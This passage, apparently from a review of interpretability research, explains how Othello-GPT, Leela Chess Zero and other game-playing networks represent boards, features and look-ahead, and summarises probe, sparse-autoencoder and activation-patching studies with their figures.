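These findings suggest that Othello-GPT is a large collection of local rules, each covering a few tiles, rather than one general procedure. A complete collection of such rules would find the legal moves on any board, however unusual. A tile is a legal move if it is empty and, in at least one direction, a line of opposing discs leads from it to one of the mover's own. There are 960 such patterns, counting every combination of playable tile, direction and line length. One layer has 2,048 neurons, so it could give every pattern its own neuron.

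Whether a network learns the complete collection of rules depends on how often each rule is useful in training. Patterns with one opposing disc are common, but a pattern with six requires an almost full line. A network that learned each pattern separately should therefore be less reliable when a move is legal only because of a long line. Even rare patterns occur many times in 20 million random games, so this weakness should be much clearer in a network trained on fewer or less varied games. Sorting errors by the length of the line would test this directly. The decision trees can't easily test it, because they are limited to four conditions and a line of three opposing discs already takes five to describe.

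Errors in the encoded board should follow a different pattern. Rules like the one for A4 are right in common cases and depend on other rules to correct them in the rest. Mistakes should therefore appear where a move looks as if it should flip a line but doesn't, especially if that situation is too rare for training to have produced a correction. A network that applied the flipping rule exactly would not make these mistakes.

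Researchers have tested the network on one rare event, the pass. The move list doesn't mark passes, so the network has to infer from the board that the same player is moving again. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that the network's predictions are legal 99.94% of the time overall but 98.67% of the time after a pass, which makes errors there more than 20 times as common. Passes probably don't explain the whole increase, since they tend to come late in the game, when the network makes more mistakes anyway.

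Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured this late decline in *From States to Dynamics* by adding up the probability that the network gives to all illegal moves, a stricter measure than checking only its top choice. This total rose during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58. The decline fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that probes also read the board less accurately near the end. It isn't clear whether the network fails to compute the board or needs it less by then.

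Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves from the activations. They divided illegal moves into three types: moves onto occupied tiles, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. Linear probes could distinguish these types from one another and from legal moves. They also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the layer-5 activations shift from one move to the next, d = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖, and checks for a point after which the shifts become unusually small. Given one illegal and one legal move, the detector scored the illegal one higher 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Using features from a sparse autoencoder, a method that breaks activations into simpler parts, raised this to about 75%.

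The detector compares the moves before and after a suspicious point, so it can identify an illegal move only once the game has continued. This limits its use for predicting failures. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the smaller shifts cause illegal moves or that both result from the same process.

### Two sets of rules in one network

If the network has learned how moves change the board, researchers should be able to see what happens when the same moves have different effects. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant. In the NoMidFlip variant, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line flip. In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move next to any disc of their own. The games are not labelled, so the network has to infer the rules from the moves.

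The networks encoded the board in nearly the same way for ordinary Othello and for a variant with different rules. Chawla and colleagues fitted probes to ordinary Othello, then used the probes' directions to change discs in the encoded board while the network was processing the variant. This worked almost as well as using probes fitted to the variant. The later layers therefore use a shared encoding of the board for both games.

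In the mixture of ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, many move lists are legal in both games but lead to different boards. The researchers traced the network's choice between the games to a small group of components in layers 4 and 5. They could push the network towards either game by changing the activity of these components. Ordinary Othello's share of the probability given to moves that are legal in only one game was 48% at first, and they could raise it to 68% or cut it to 1%.

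Switching these components off lowered the total probability of legal moves only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but it raised the probability of moves that are legal only in the wrong game from 0.01% to 1.15%. An overall accuracy score would barely change without these components, because most positions don't depend on them.

DelFlank gives a more direct test of rare positions. Of 20 million random DelFlank training games, Chawla and colleagues expected about 19 to be legal in both DelFlank and ordinary Othello at move 10, and at most one after move 12. Longer move lists that are legal in both games are therefore out-of-distribution for DelFlank, though its rules still define a board for each. On these lists, the probe for the DelFlank board was only 67% accurate in layer 5, while the probe for the ordinary board was 99% accurate. On random DelFlank games, the DelFlank probe was highly accurate.

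The network thus computes the DelFlank board for common lists of moves but not for rare ones to which the same rules apply. This behaviour suits its training, because one of these rare lists almost certainly comes from ordinary Othello, and predicting ordinary moves is the best policy. The network still has some ability to compute the DelFlank board for them, since the DelFlank probe's accuracy in layer 5 rose to 77% when the researchers pushed the activations in layer 2 towards DelFlank. But a board encoding found on typical games may be absent on unusual ones, and researchers can't assume that the network will use a rule wherever it applies.

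### Can a network play legally without a coherent board?

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that legal moves are poor evidence for an internal model of a game. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which play continues until every column is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that picks any of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board. It can make an illegal move only once a column is full.

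They propose a stricter standard. Let s be a list of moves that leads to position q. A network has recovered the game if

L_network(s) = L_game(q)

for every position q and every s that leads to it, where L is the set of all legal continuations, of any length. This gives two tests. If two lists lead to the same board, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different boards, it should allow some continuations after one that it rejects after the other, and these should match the real differences.

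Vafa and colleagues ran these tests on Li and colleagues' two networks. They also had each network generate whole games and replaced some of its moves with random legal ones, which they call detours.

| Test | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same continuations | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Differences between boards that are real | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Real differences that the network makes | 0.27 | 1.00 |
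| Fully legal games without detours | 100% | 100% |
| Fully legal games, 1% of moves replaced | 66% | 99% |
| Fully legal games, 10% of moves replaced | 5% | 97% |

The score of zero is partly due to how the test works. It treats a continuation as allowed if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1%. A network trained on championship games gives low probabilities to bad moves even when they are legal. A move may therefore fall just above the threshold after one list and just below it after another, and one such difference is enough to fail the pair. However, the detour test doesn't use a threshold, and it confirms the problem. When 1% of moves are replaced, a bit under half of all games should contain a detour, so a failure rate of 34% means that most games with at least one detour failed.

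The objection is therefore right about the championship network, but it doesn't undermine the main intervention results. Nanda and colleagues used the network trained on random games, as did Li and colleagues in their printed example, and that network passes all of Vafa and colleagues' tests. The probes are also less accurate on the championship network, where at best they misread 9.4% of tiles, or about six per board, compared with about one per board in the random-game network. Poor board encoding and poor handling of detours occur together here, but two networks are too few to establish a rule.

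The championship network trained on about 180 times fewer games than the random-game network, so it may have learned the rules less well because it had less data, not because the games were played by experts. Training a network on 112,000 random games would separate the two explanations.

Training on random games doesn't guarantee reliable play in chess either. Balogh and Jelasity built an opponent that looks for the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. Their networks trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves in at least 99.75% of ordinary test positions. Yet the opponent forced an illegal move in 97% of games against the one trained to predict the next move in 10 million random games. Vafa and colleagues' tests use sampled positions, so they could miss such weaknesses in Othello-GPT.

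The Lichess network seemed more reliable, making an illegal move in about 39% of games that began with openings from its training data. When Balogh and Jelasity started from 30 random moves by each player instead, the figure rose to 86%. They suggest that the network had seemed reliable because it tends to steer games back towards familiar positions, which leaves its knowledge of the rules largely untested. Many of their networks also became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data.

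## Can learned features be found without naming them in advance?

The probes and interventions in Othello-GPT worked because researchers could label every tile. Nobody has labels for most of what makes a chess move good, and a network may rely on properties that no chess player has named. Some researchers therefore break the activations into parts first and then try to find out what each part means.

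### Why single neurons are a poor place to start

Individual neurons are the obvious place to look for features. Singh and colleagues showed that just under half of the neurons in one layer of Othello-GPT have a clear meaning, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network tracks more properties than it has neurons and represents each property as a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, with the patterns overlapping. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) adopts this explanation.

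Suppose a network has two neurons. Property A raises the first by 1, property B raises the second by 1, and property C raises both by 0.7. The first neuron then responds to both A and C, even if those properties are unrelated.

With more neurons, the overlaps can be much smaller. According to Cao and colleagues, two random directions in a layer with 512 activations typically have a cosine of about 0.035, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. Thousands of properties can therefore share the layer with little interference if only a few are present at once. That condition is plausible in chess, where a position contains only a few of the possible forks, pins and weak pawns.

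### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. Researchers train it on activations from one layer of the game-playing network, whose own weights stay fixed. From the activations x it computes

f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d.

The list f(x) contains the strength of each feature, which is never negative. It is usually much longer than x. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a sum of the directions of the active features, weighted by their strengths, plus a constant b_d. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

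‖x − x̂‖ + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x).

The first term is the error in reproducing x, and the second is a penalty on active features. If λ is close to zero, the autoencoder can reproduce x accurately by using many features at once, but individual features may not mean anything. If λ is large, few features are active and x̂ loses detail. Researchers train many autoencoders with different values of λ and look for the point where allowing more active features no longer improves accuracy much.

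The penalty also weakens features that should be active, which makes x̂ less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues counter this by changing the penalty during training from Σ fᵢ to Σ fᵢ^0.2, which comes closer to counting the active features.

A transcoder is a variant that imitates a layer's computation. It receives the layer's input x and tries to produce the layer's output y:

z = TopK(W_E x + b_E)

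ŷ = W_D z + b_D.

TopK keeps the K strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so researchers choose the number of active features directly. An autoencoder's features describe the activations at one point in the network, while a transcoder's describe how a layer turns its input into its output. Transcoders therefore make it easier to follow a computation from layer to layer.

### Checking a meaning by rule

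Neither method supplies the meaning of a feature. Researchers usually look at the inputs that activate the feature most and guess what they have in common. Checking such a guess in ordinary text requires a judgement about every passage, but in chess a short program can check thousands of positions for a knight on f3 or a pinned piece.

As an illustration, suppose that researchers think a feature means "the player to move has a pinned piece". The feature fires on 200 test positions, and 180 of them have a pinned piece. The test set contains 300 such positions in all. Then

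precision = 180/200 = 0.9

recall = 180/300 = 0.6.

The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.72. When this feature fires, there is almost always a pin, but it fails to fire in 120 positions that have one. The network either detects those pins in some other way or misses them, so those positions would be good places to look for mistakes.

The rule has to match the way the network represents the board. Karvonen and colleagues found a feature that seemed to mean "a knight on e2 or e7", an odd pair of squares. It probably responds to an opposing knight one row in front of the opponent's back rank, which is e2 when Black is to move and e7 when White is.

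### From 9 of 180 features to most of the board

An early attempt on Othello-GPT went badly, as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues reported in 2024 in *Research report: Sparse autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT*, which Cao and colleagues cite. Linear probes can read almost the whole board from the same network, so the network contained the information, but the autoencoder had not separated it into one feature per fact.

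Karvonen and colleagues built a benchmark to measure progress on this problem. They trained more than 500 autoencoders on Othello-GPT and as many on the chess language model that Karvonen had trained on Lichess games. They then used two scores:

- Coverage takes the feature with the best F1 score for each fact about the board, such as "a white knight on f3", and averages these scores over all the facts.
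- Board reconstruction uses the features jointly. Each feature gets the label of every fact that it indicates with at least 95% precision in 1,000 games. In 1,000 other games, the researchers rebuild each board from the labels of the features that fire, and calculate the F1 score of the result.

The table gives the best scores.

| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
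|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These scores aren't directly comparable with 9 out of 180, but a reconstruction score of 0.95 means that the best autoencoder's features can together be used to reconstruct most of the Othello board. Coverage is lower because many features stand for combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. Such a feature fires only when both pieces are there, so it misses every board that has just one of them.

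The coverage score for Othello is probably too low. When Cao and colleagues used the benchmark, they noticed that its program ignores the 64 facts about empty tiles but still divides by all 192 facts (three possible states for each of 64 tiles). Even perfect features can therefore score only 128/192 = 0.667. If the published 0.52 came from the same calculation, the corrected figure is 0.78. The probe's 0.99 is above that maximum, so it must come from a different calculation, and the table overstates the gap between the two methods.

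The choice of autoencoder also matters. Cao and colleagues compared eight designs on Othello-GPT, all with roughly 180 to 260 features active at a time. Reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, so a poor score may reflect the autoencoder more than the network. The usual general measures, accuracy and sparsity, can miss differences between autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders with 4,096 and 8,192 features did equally well on both measures, but the larger ones had better board scores.

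### Forks, pins and checks

Besides the simple fact of where a piece is, Karvonen and colleagues tested properties that matter for choosing a move. The table shows F1 scores for some of these properties.

| Property, for the player to move | Linear probe | Best single feature | Best single feature, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
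| Has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Has a pinned piece | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Features from the untrained network detect the bishop pair almost as well as features from the trained one, probably because players tend to lose a bishop as the game goes on, so the length of the move list is a good clue. The 0.54 for "can give check" is also worth very little. A feature that fires on every position has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the property's frequency p, which gives

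F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

If a check is possible in 35% of positions, this useless feature scores 0.52.

The linear probe also does poorly on forks and pins, so the autoencoder may have missed nothing there. The network may not represent these properties as directions, or at all. Karvonen and colleagues say it would take further experiments to tell. Pinned pieces also caused the illegal moves that Mészáros and colleagues recorded when they tested a different chess network on unusual puzzles.

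### Features in Leela Chess Zero

Karvonen's language model is a weak player compared with the networks that chess programs use. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to a 15-layer version of Leela's network, playing without search. The researchers trained transcoders for the part of each layer that processes one square at a time, and a similar set of sparse features for the attention heads. Each attention feature adds up contributions from other squares, so the researchers can see which squares its activation came from.

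Each layer has 16,384 features of each type, and 30 of each type are active on a square at once. The whole network has about 490,000 features. Lin and colleagues wrote rules for 21 of the network's features and tested the rules on positions from Lichess games.

| Proposed meaning of the active square | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Holds an opposing knight | 100 | 100 |
| Own pawn can capture a piece here | 97.0 | 86.6 |
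| Own knight can reach it | 100 | 61.3 |
| Destination of the network's preferred move | 99.2 | 78.7 |
| Own queen or rook can give mate here | 64.5 | 75.2 |
| Opposing queen threatens mate in one here | 67.0 | 10.0 |
| Own queen or rook will be lost after a check | 71.5 | 11.6 |

The simple features match their rules almost perfectly, while the tactical ones do much worse. Lin and colleagues think recall is low because the network divides a tactic among several narrower features, each covering some of the cases. This is plausible, and testing the rule on those features together would help confirm it. Until then, researchers can't use the mate-threat feature to predict when Leela will miss a threat, because the feature is inactive in 90% of the positions that have one.

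The 21 features are also a selection, so they are weak evidence about the other 490,000. A rating exercise gives a better idea of the typical feature. Three chess players scored features from 1 to 5 for how consistently each one responded to one thing, without knowing which type they were looking at. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and ordinary neurons 2.05. The players also rated the transcoder and attention features as more complex than the neurons, so simplicity doesn't explain their higher consistency scores.

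### Tracing a missed checkmate

Lin and colleagues used the features to map how Leela's network reaches a move. They subtracted one feature's contribution from the activations, ran the rest of the network as usual, and recorded how much the probability of the move changed. They kept the 200 features with the largest effects and connected two features if removing the earlier one changed the strength of the later one by more than 10%.

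In their main example, White's queen can give checkmate by capturing the pawn on h7. The network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7. The failure is unusual, since the same network solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles. The researchers tested three parts of the map.

The checkmate depends on White's bishop on d3, which protects the queen on h7. Three attention features carry information from d3 to h7. Blocking that connection in all three lowered the probability of the mating move only from 28.8% to 23.4%. Subtracting twice the features' contribution lowered it to 0.7%, but this does more than remove the information and may create a state that no real position produces. If the move's probability depends on the bishop, most of the information must reach h7 by other routes.

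The checkmate also works only because Black's rook on f7 doesn't defend h7. Another feature marks squares that an opposing rook covers, and it was active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%, as one would expect if the network uses the feature to judge whether Black can recapture.

The most surprising finding is that White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, makes the network less likely to choose the mating move. The probability of that move rose to 91.7% when Lin and colleagues removed the pawn, and to 90.6% when they left it on the board but switched off the feature that detects it. They suggest that the pawn makes White's queen and king look safe, which leads the network to favor a cautious move.

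The evidence for that last step is much weaker. Suppressing a feature connected with queen safety raised the probability of the mating move by 3.6 percentage points. Copying a threat near White's king to another square lowered the probability of the rival pawn capture by 3.2 points. The pawn feature had an effect of 62 points, so most of what happens between that feature and the move remains unexplained.

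The trace covers only one position, so it can't show whether a pawn that guards the queen or king generally suppresses mating moves, but it does suggest a test. If such pawns do have this effect, Leela's rare mate-in-one failures should be more common in positions that contain one, and removing the pawn should correct many of those failures.

Lin and colleagues also compared the features behind the network's two most probable moves. They listed the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number of features in both lists by the number in either. The average overlap was 7.1%, compared with 0.17% for randomly chosen features. The overlap was 1.6% when one move was much more probable than the other and 8.4% when their probabilities were close. They conclude that the network evaluates different moves largely in parallel. The low overlap is partly a result of the network's design,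 which scores a move from the activations on its starting square and its destination. When both moves began on the same square, the overlap was 13.7%.

### What an unselected sample looks like

Most published features were chosen because they make sense. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer sample from Maia-3, the network that imitates human players. The researchers trained a transcoder on the fourth and fifth of its eight layers and tried to describe the first 20 features from each. The order of the features is arbitrary, so this is close to a random sample.

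Maia-3 processes each of the 64 squares separately, as Leela does, so the researchers could see both the positions and the squares where a feature was active. Some features made no sense until the researchers looked at the squares. One responds to an empty square beside a rook in the corner, which would be hard to guess from the positions alone. Others respond to an opposing knight pinned by the player's bishop, or to a king in danger of mate on the back rank.

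Of the 38 features with printed descriptions, six are marked as not interpretable and a seventh as only partly interpretable. At least two of the descriptions combine unrelated things. One feature responds either to a rook in the corner or to a possible move by a centre pawn, and another either to queenside castling or to tension between two particular pawns. Neurons are hard to read because they mix meanings in the same way, so the transcoder has not fully removed the problem.

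Monroe and colleagues call these results preliminary. They based the descriptions on the positions where each feature is most active, without measuring precision or recall. This matters because a feature can have a convincing description and still be inactive in most of the positions that fit it, as Lin and colleagues' figures show.

### Concepts that nobody has named

Even when features are found without labels, someone must eventually recognise what they mean, so it is easy to overlook concepts that a strong program uses but people don't know. Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero by comparing good and bad lines of play instead of positions with and without a known property.

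The researchers recorded the network's activations along the line that AlphaZero's search rated best in a position and along lines it rated lower. They then looked for a direction, using as few activations as possible, along which the best line scored higher than the others. Each direction is a candidate concept, found without labels from AlphaZero's ratings of the lines.

Many directions found this way could be useless, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that score highly for the concept. They kept the concept if that version then chose the mature program's moves more often in other positions of the same kind. To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether activations from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce its direction more accurately than activations from human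 games.

Finally, they tried to teach the remaining concepts to four grandmasters. The players first solved positions that illustrate a concept, then studied such positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new ones. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

A grandmaster who has learned the concept can anticipate AlphaZero's move in positions that weren't in the lesson and that no rule describes, so this is one of the few tests in which people use an explanation to predict play on new positions. But the test included only four players, and they may have improved because they got used to AlphaZero's general style and learned to consider moves they would normally reject. A comparison with grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would separate this effect from learning the concept. The test also measures whether players find good moves,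 not whether they can identify positions where AlphaZero goes wrong.

### Unstable features and the unexplained remainder

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that independently trained autoencoders can learn different individual features, while the subspaces those features occupy recur. A subspace is the set of all mixtures of a group of directions. For example, one training run might produce separate features for an attacked queen and an attacked rook. Another might produce one feature for any attacked major piece and one that distinguishes queens from rooks, which together contain the same information as the first pair.

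The seed, which sets the random starting weights, can therefore affect which features researchers find and name. This matters for traces like that of Leela's missed mate, whose steps are individual features. Repeating the trace with newly trained transcoders would show which steps reflect the network itself rather than one particular way of dividing up its activations. But the effect of removing the g2 pawn from the board doesn't depend on any autoencoder.

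The features also leave part of the activations unexplained. In Leela, they accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the output of every layer component that Lin and colleagues replaced, with the lowest figures for attention in the middle layers. The researchers change features inside the original network, where the unexplained part still affects the move. The effects they measure are real, but a map of features can't show what the unexplained part contributes.

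A common check is to replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and measure how much worse the network's predictions become. Karvonen and colleagues report the result on a scale where 1 means the predictions are no worse and 0 means they are as bad as if the layer's activations had all been set to zero. Because the score is an average over ordinary games, an autoencoder can score close to 1 and still lose information the network needs in a few rare positions.

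Those rare positions are often the ones where generalisation is in doubt. An autoencoder trained on Lichess games barely lowers its training error by learning a feature that matters only on strange boards, so its reconstruction error may be highest there. Researchers could test this by measuring the error on Chess960 positions or boards with randomly scattered pieces. If it is much higher than in ordinary games, a list of features from ordinary games would be a poor basis for predicting how the network will play on those boards.

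## Does a chess network look ahead, and does that decide its move?

A list of features describes the current position, but the best move often depends on positions that haven't arisen yet. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which White moves a knight to g6, where it attacks the king in the corner. Black has to capture the knight with a pawn, which opens the file in front of the king, and White's rook gives checkmate from h4.

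A network could find the knight move because it has learned that this sacrifice tends to work when the king is in the corner and a rook can reach the open file. It could also find the move by look-ahead, representing the rook's arrival on h4 and working out what follows. The difference matters in new positions. Suppose Black also has a bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the rook's check. A network that relies on the pattern would still give up the knight, unless its training included enough positions in which such a block stopped the attack. A network that looks ahead could find the block by applying its ordinary rules for bishop moves and rook checks, even if no training position had combined them in this way.

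### The network and the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues studied a 15-layer policy network from Leela Chess Zero, running it without search. A bot that used a slightly smaller version of this network, also without search, reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess.

Leela's network scores a move from the activations on its starting square and its destination. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might store information about future moves in the same way, so in the example, h4 would hold information about the rook moving there.

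Leela's network normally takes the current position and the seven before it as input. The researchers trained it a little further to use only the current position, so they could alter a position without inventing a game that led to it. The adjusted network played as well as the original.

They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose solutions have at least three moves, counting each side's moves separately. They kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

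- Leela gave at least 50% to each of the player's moves in the solution.
- A much weaker network, with 390,000 weights, gave none of those moves more than 10%.
- The weaker network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, which suggests that the reply is more or less forced.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player first moved to, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Before filtering, the figure was 47%.

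### How activation patching works

Activation patching measures how much a network's output depends on the information at one place inside it. The Othello interventions changed activations in a direction that came from a probe. Patching copies activations from another position instead, so researchers don't need to know how the network encodes the information. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues proceeded as follows:

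1. They ran the network on the original position and recorded the probability p of the correct move.
2. They made a slightly altered position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. The change had to lower Leela's probability for the correct move to under 10% while barely affecting the weaker network. In the knight example, the change is on h6, between the rook's destination and the king.
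3. They ran the network on the altered position and saved its activations.
4. They ran it on the original position again. This time, at one layer, they replaced the activations of one square with the saved ones and let the later layers continue as usual.
5. They calculated how far the log odds of the correct move fell, where p′ is its new probability: ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p′/(1 − p′)).
6. They repeated this for every square and every layer.

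The weaker network helps exclude obvious changes to the position. If a change added a black pawn attacking g6, for example, even a simple rule could reject the knight move, so patching would reveal little about look-ahead.

In the early layers, the altered square had by far the largest effect, because it is the only difference between the two inputs. In the late layers, the destination of the first move had the largest effect, because the network computes that move's score there. In the middle layers, the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) also had a large effect. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

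The destination square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect when it differed from that of the first move. Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why, but one possibility they suggest is that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network doesn't make the player's first move look any worse.

### From the third move back to the first

If the network uses information on h4 to decide on a move to g6, that information has to get from one square to the other. By patching whole attention heads, Jenner and colleagues identified one of the network's 360 heads, L12H12 in layer 12, as a likely route. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. They set to zero the single weight through which the first move's destination receives information from the third move's destination. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough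 to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, though, removing the single weight had less effect, so the information probably has other routes too.

Other heads seem to compute what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached. The researchers inspected the heads and found 22 that mostly link squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the network looks ahead to a rook move to h4, the rook heads should carry information out of h4 even though the rook is not there yet. The researchers blocked this flow, except to the rook's starting square. In 60% of puzzles with solutions longer than three moves, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the flow out of a random square, had little effect.

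Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to find the destination of the third move, t₃, from the destination of the first, t₁:

P(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y(h_yᵀUᵀV h_t₁ + c).

Here h_y stands for the activations on square y, the matrices U and V and the constant c are learned, and softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. After layer 12, the probe chose the right square in 92% of test puzzles, compared with 15% for probes on an untrained network. The probe could score this high only because the researchers had selected puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clearly best line. If several third moves were equally good, no probe could reliably pick the listed one.

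### Look-ahead, or patterns several moves long?

The choice of puzzles also limits how far the results apply to ordinary play. The researchers chose puzzles that a weak network fails and Leela solves, because look-ahead is most likely in those positions. They claim only that Leela looks ahead in some positions. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, the single connection in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other 4,095 weights together.

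A harder problem is that learned patterns could produce much the same results. Suppose the network has learned to sacrifice the knight on g6 whenever the rook can reach h4 and nothing can block the check. It would still need information about h4, so patching that square would disrupt its choice. A probe could also read the rook move from the activations, because the pattern and that move nearly always occur together. The experiments show that the network uses information about the third move, but not whether it got that information by following the moves or by matching a pattern learned for this type of attack.

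There may be no sharp boundary between matching patterns and looking ahead. A pattern might apply only to these exact squares, or also to their mirror image, or to any file on which a rook can give mate. A broader pattern would also cover checkmates by other pieces and attacks on the queen. The most general case is a procedure that works out the consequences of any move. The same rook, bishop and knight heads contribute to many different tactics, which suggests that what Leela's network has learned is much more general than the narrowest of these patterns. How general it is determines which new positions the network can handle. The puzzles can't show this, because although the exact positions were probably new to Leela, the tactics in them were probably familiar from its training.

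A training experiment could help show whether Leela's value output relies on look-ahead or stored patterns. Researchers could remove one mating pattern from the positions used to train the value output but keep it in those used to train the policy output. If the value output relies on look-ahead, it should still recognise the win, because the network can predict the moves and already recognises checkmate. If it relies on stored patterns, it should often miss the win, although it might use the pattern learned through policy training because both outputs share the same 15 layers. In Sokoban, researchers can run a simpler test by giving a network puzzles larger than any it trained on.

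### Longer lines and rival lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves of a solution. The seventh move is the player's fourth, with three replies in between. Probes identified a move's destination less accurately the later the move was. Accuracy for the seventh move was low, though still better than on an untrained network. Cruz thinks the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead. If so, Leela's network should do worse on puzzles in which the first move makes sense only because of what happens after the seventh.

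Cruz also sorted the puzzles by which moves share a destination. L12H12 matters most in puzzles like the knight sacrifice, where the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed and the third move lands elsewhere. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. L12H12 also matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head in layer 12 matters more in those that don't.

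This dependence on the type of puzzle is some evidence against a general procedure, which should work in much the same way whether or not a capture happens on a certain square. But L12H12 seems to respond to the sequence of sacrifice, capture and follow-up whether it starts on the first move or later in the line. It is not obvious why a network that had learned separate patterns for each depth would use the same head for all of them. Cruz acknowledges that the study can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and leaves positions absent from the training data to future work.

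A further test used 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines, where Leela gave each first move a probability of about 50%. Patching the destination square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. How strongly the network favors a move therefore depends partly on the follow-up, even when there is a good alternative. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' finding that Leela's network evaluates different moves largely in parallel. The test doesn't show that the network compares the lines step by step, as a search program would.

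### Reading a move at every layer

Even if the network looks ahead, it may not play the best move it finds that way. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, the researchers tested this on the same Leela network with the logit lens, which shows the move the network would choose if it stopped at a given layer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling that the network applies between layers, and fed the result to the policy output without retraining it. They then played games between different layers, using the moves each layer chose. The layers are numbered from 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.

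| Where the move comes from | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Full network | 2268 |

In most positions, a layer's ranking of the moves has little in common with the final ranking until about layer 12. In one puzzle whose solution begins with a knight sacrifice, the input favoured queen moves, the early layers favoured captures, and layers 9 and 10 favoured a losing queen check. Layer 12 gave a quiet rook move a probability of 52%, but the full network gave the knight sacrifice 88%.

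The researchers use the term "forgotten puzzles" for those in which the correct move ranks first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Using filters modelled on those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 puzzles that the network solves. For forgotten puzzles, they also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once it reached those positions, so the network could finish the winning line even though it didn't choose the first move.

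The layers' choices vary so much that one of them could pick the correct move by luck. The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The destination of the third move again stood out in the middle layers. The effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, but this is partly because the correct move starts with a lower probability, which can't fall as far. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

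Look-ahead therefore seems to work in much the same way in both sets, but it may not explain why the correct move ranked first in every forgotten puzzle. To check, the researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown signs of look-ahead and the correct move ranked first at layer 13. When they blocked the connection in L12H12, the move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they blocked the head's 4,095 other connections. Blocking a similar connection in layer 13 as well raised the share to 44.4%. Look-ahead may have decided the move in more puzzles than this, because information can take other routes, but the network may have used simpler rules to find the move in many of the rest.

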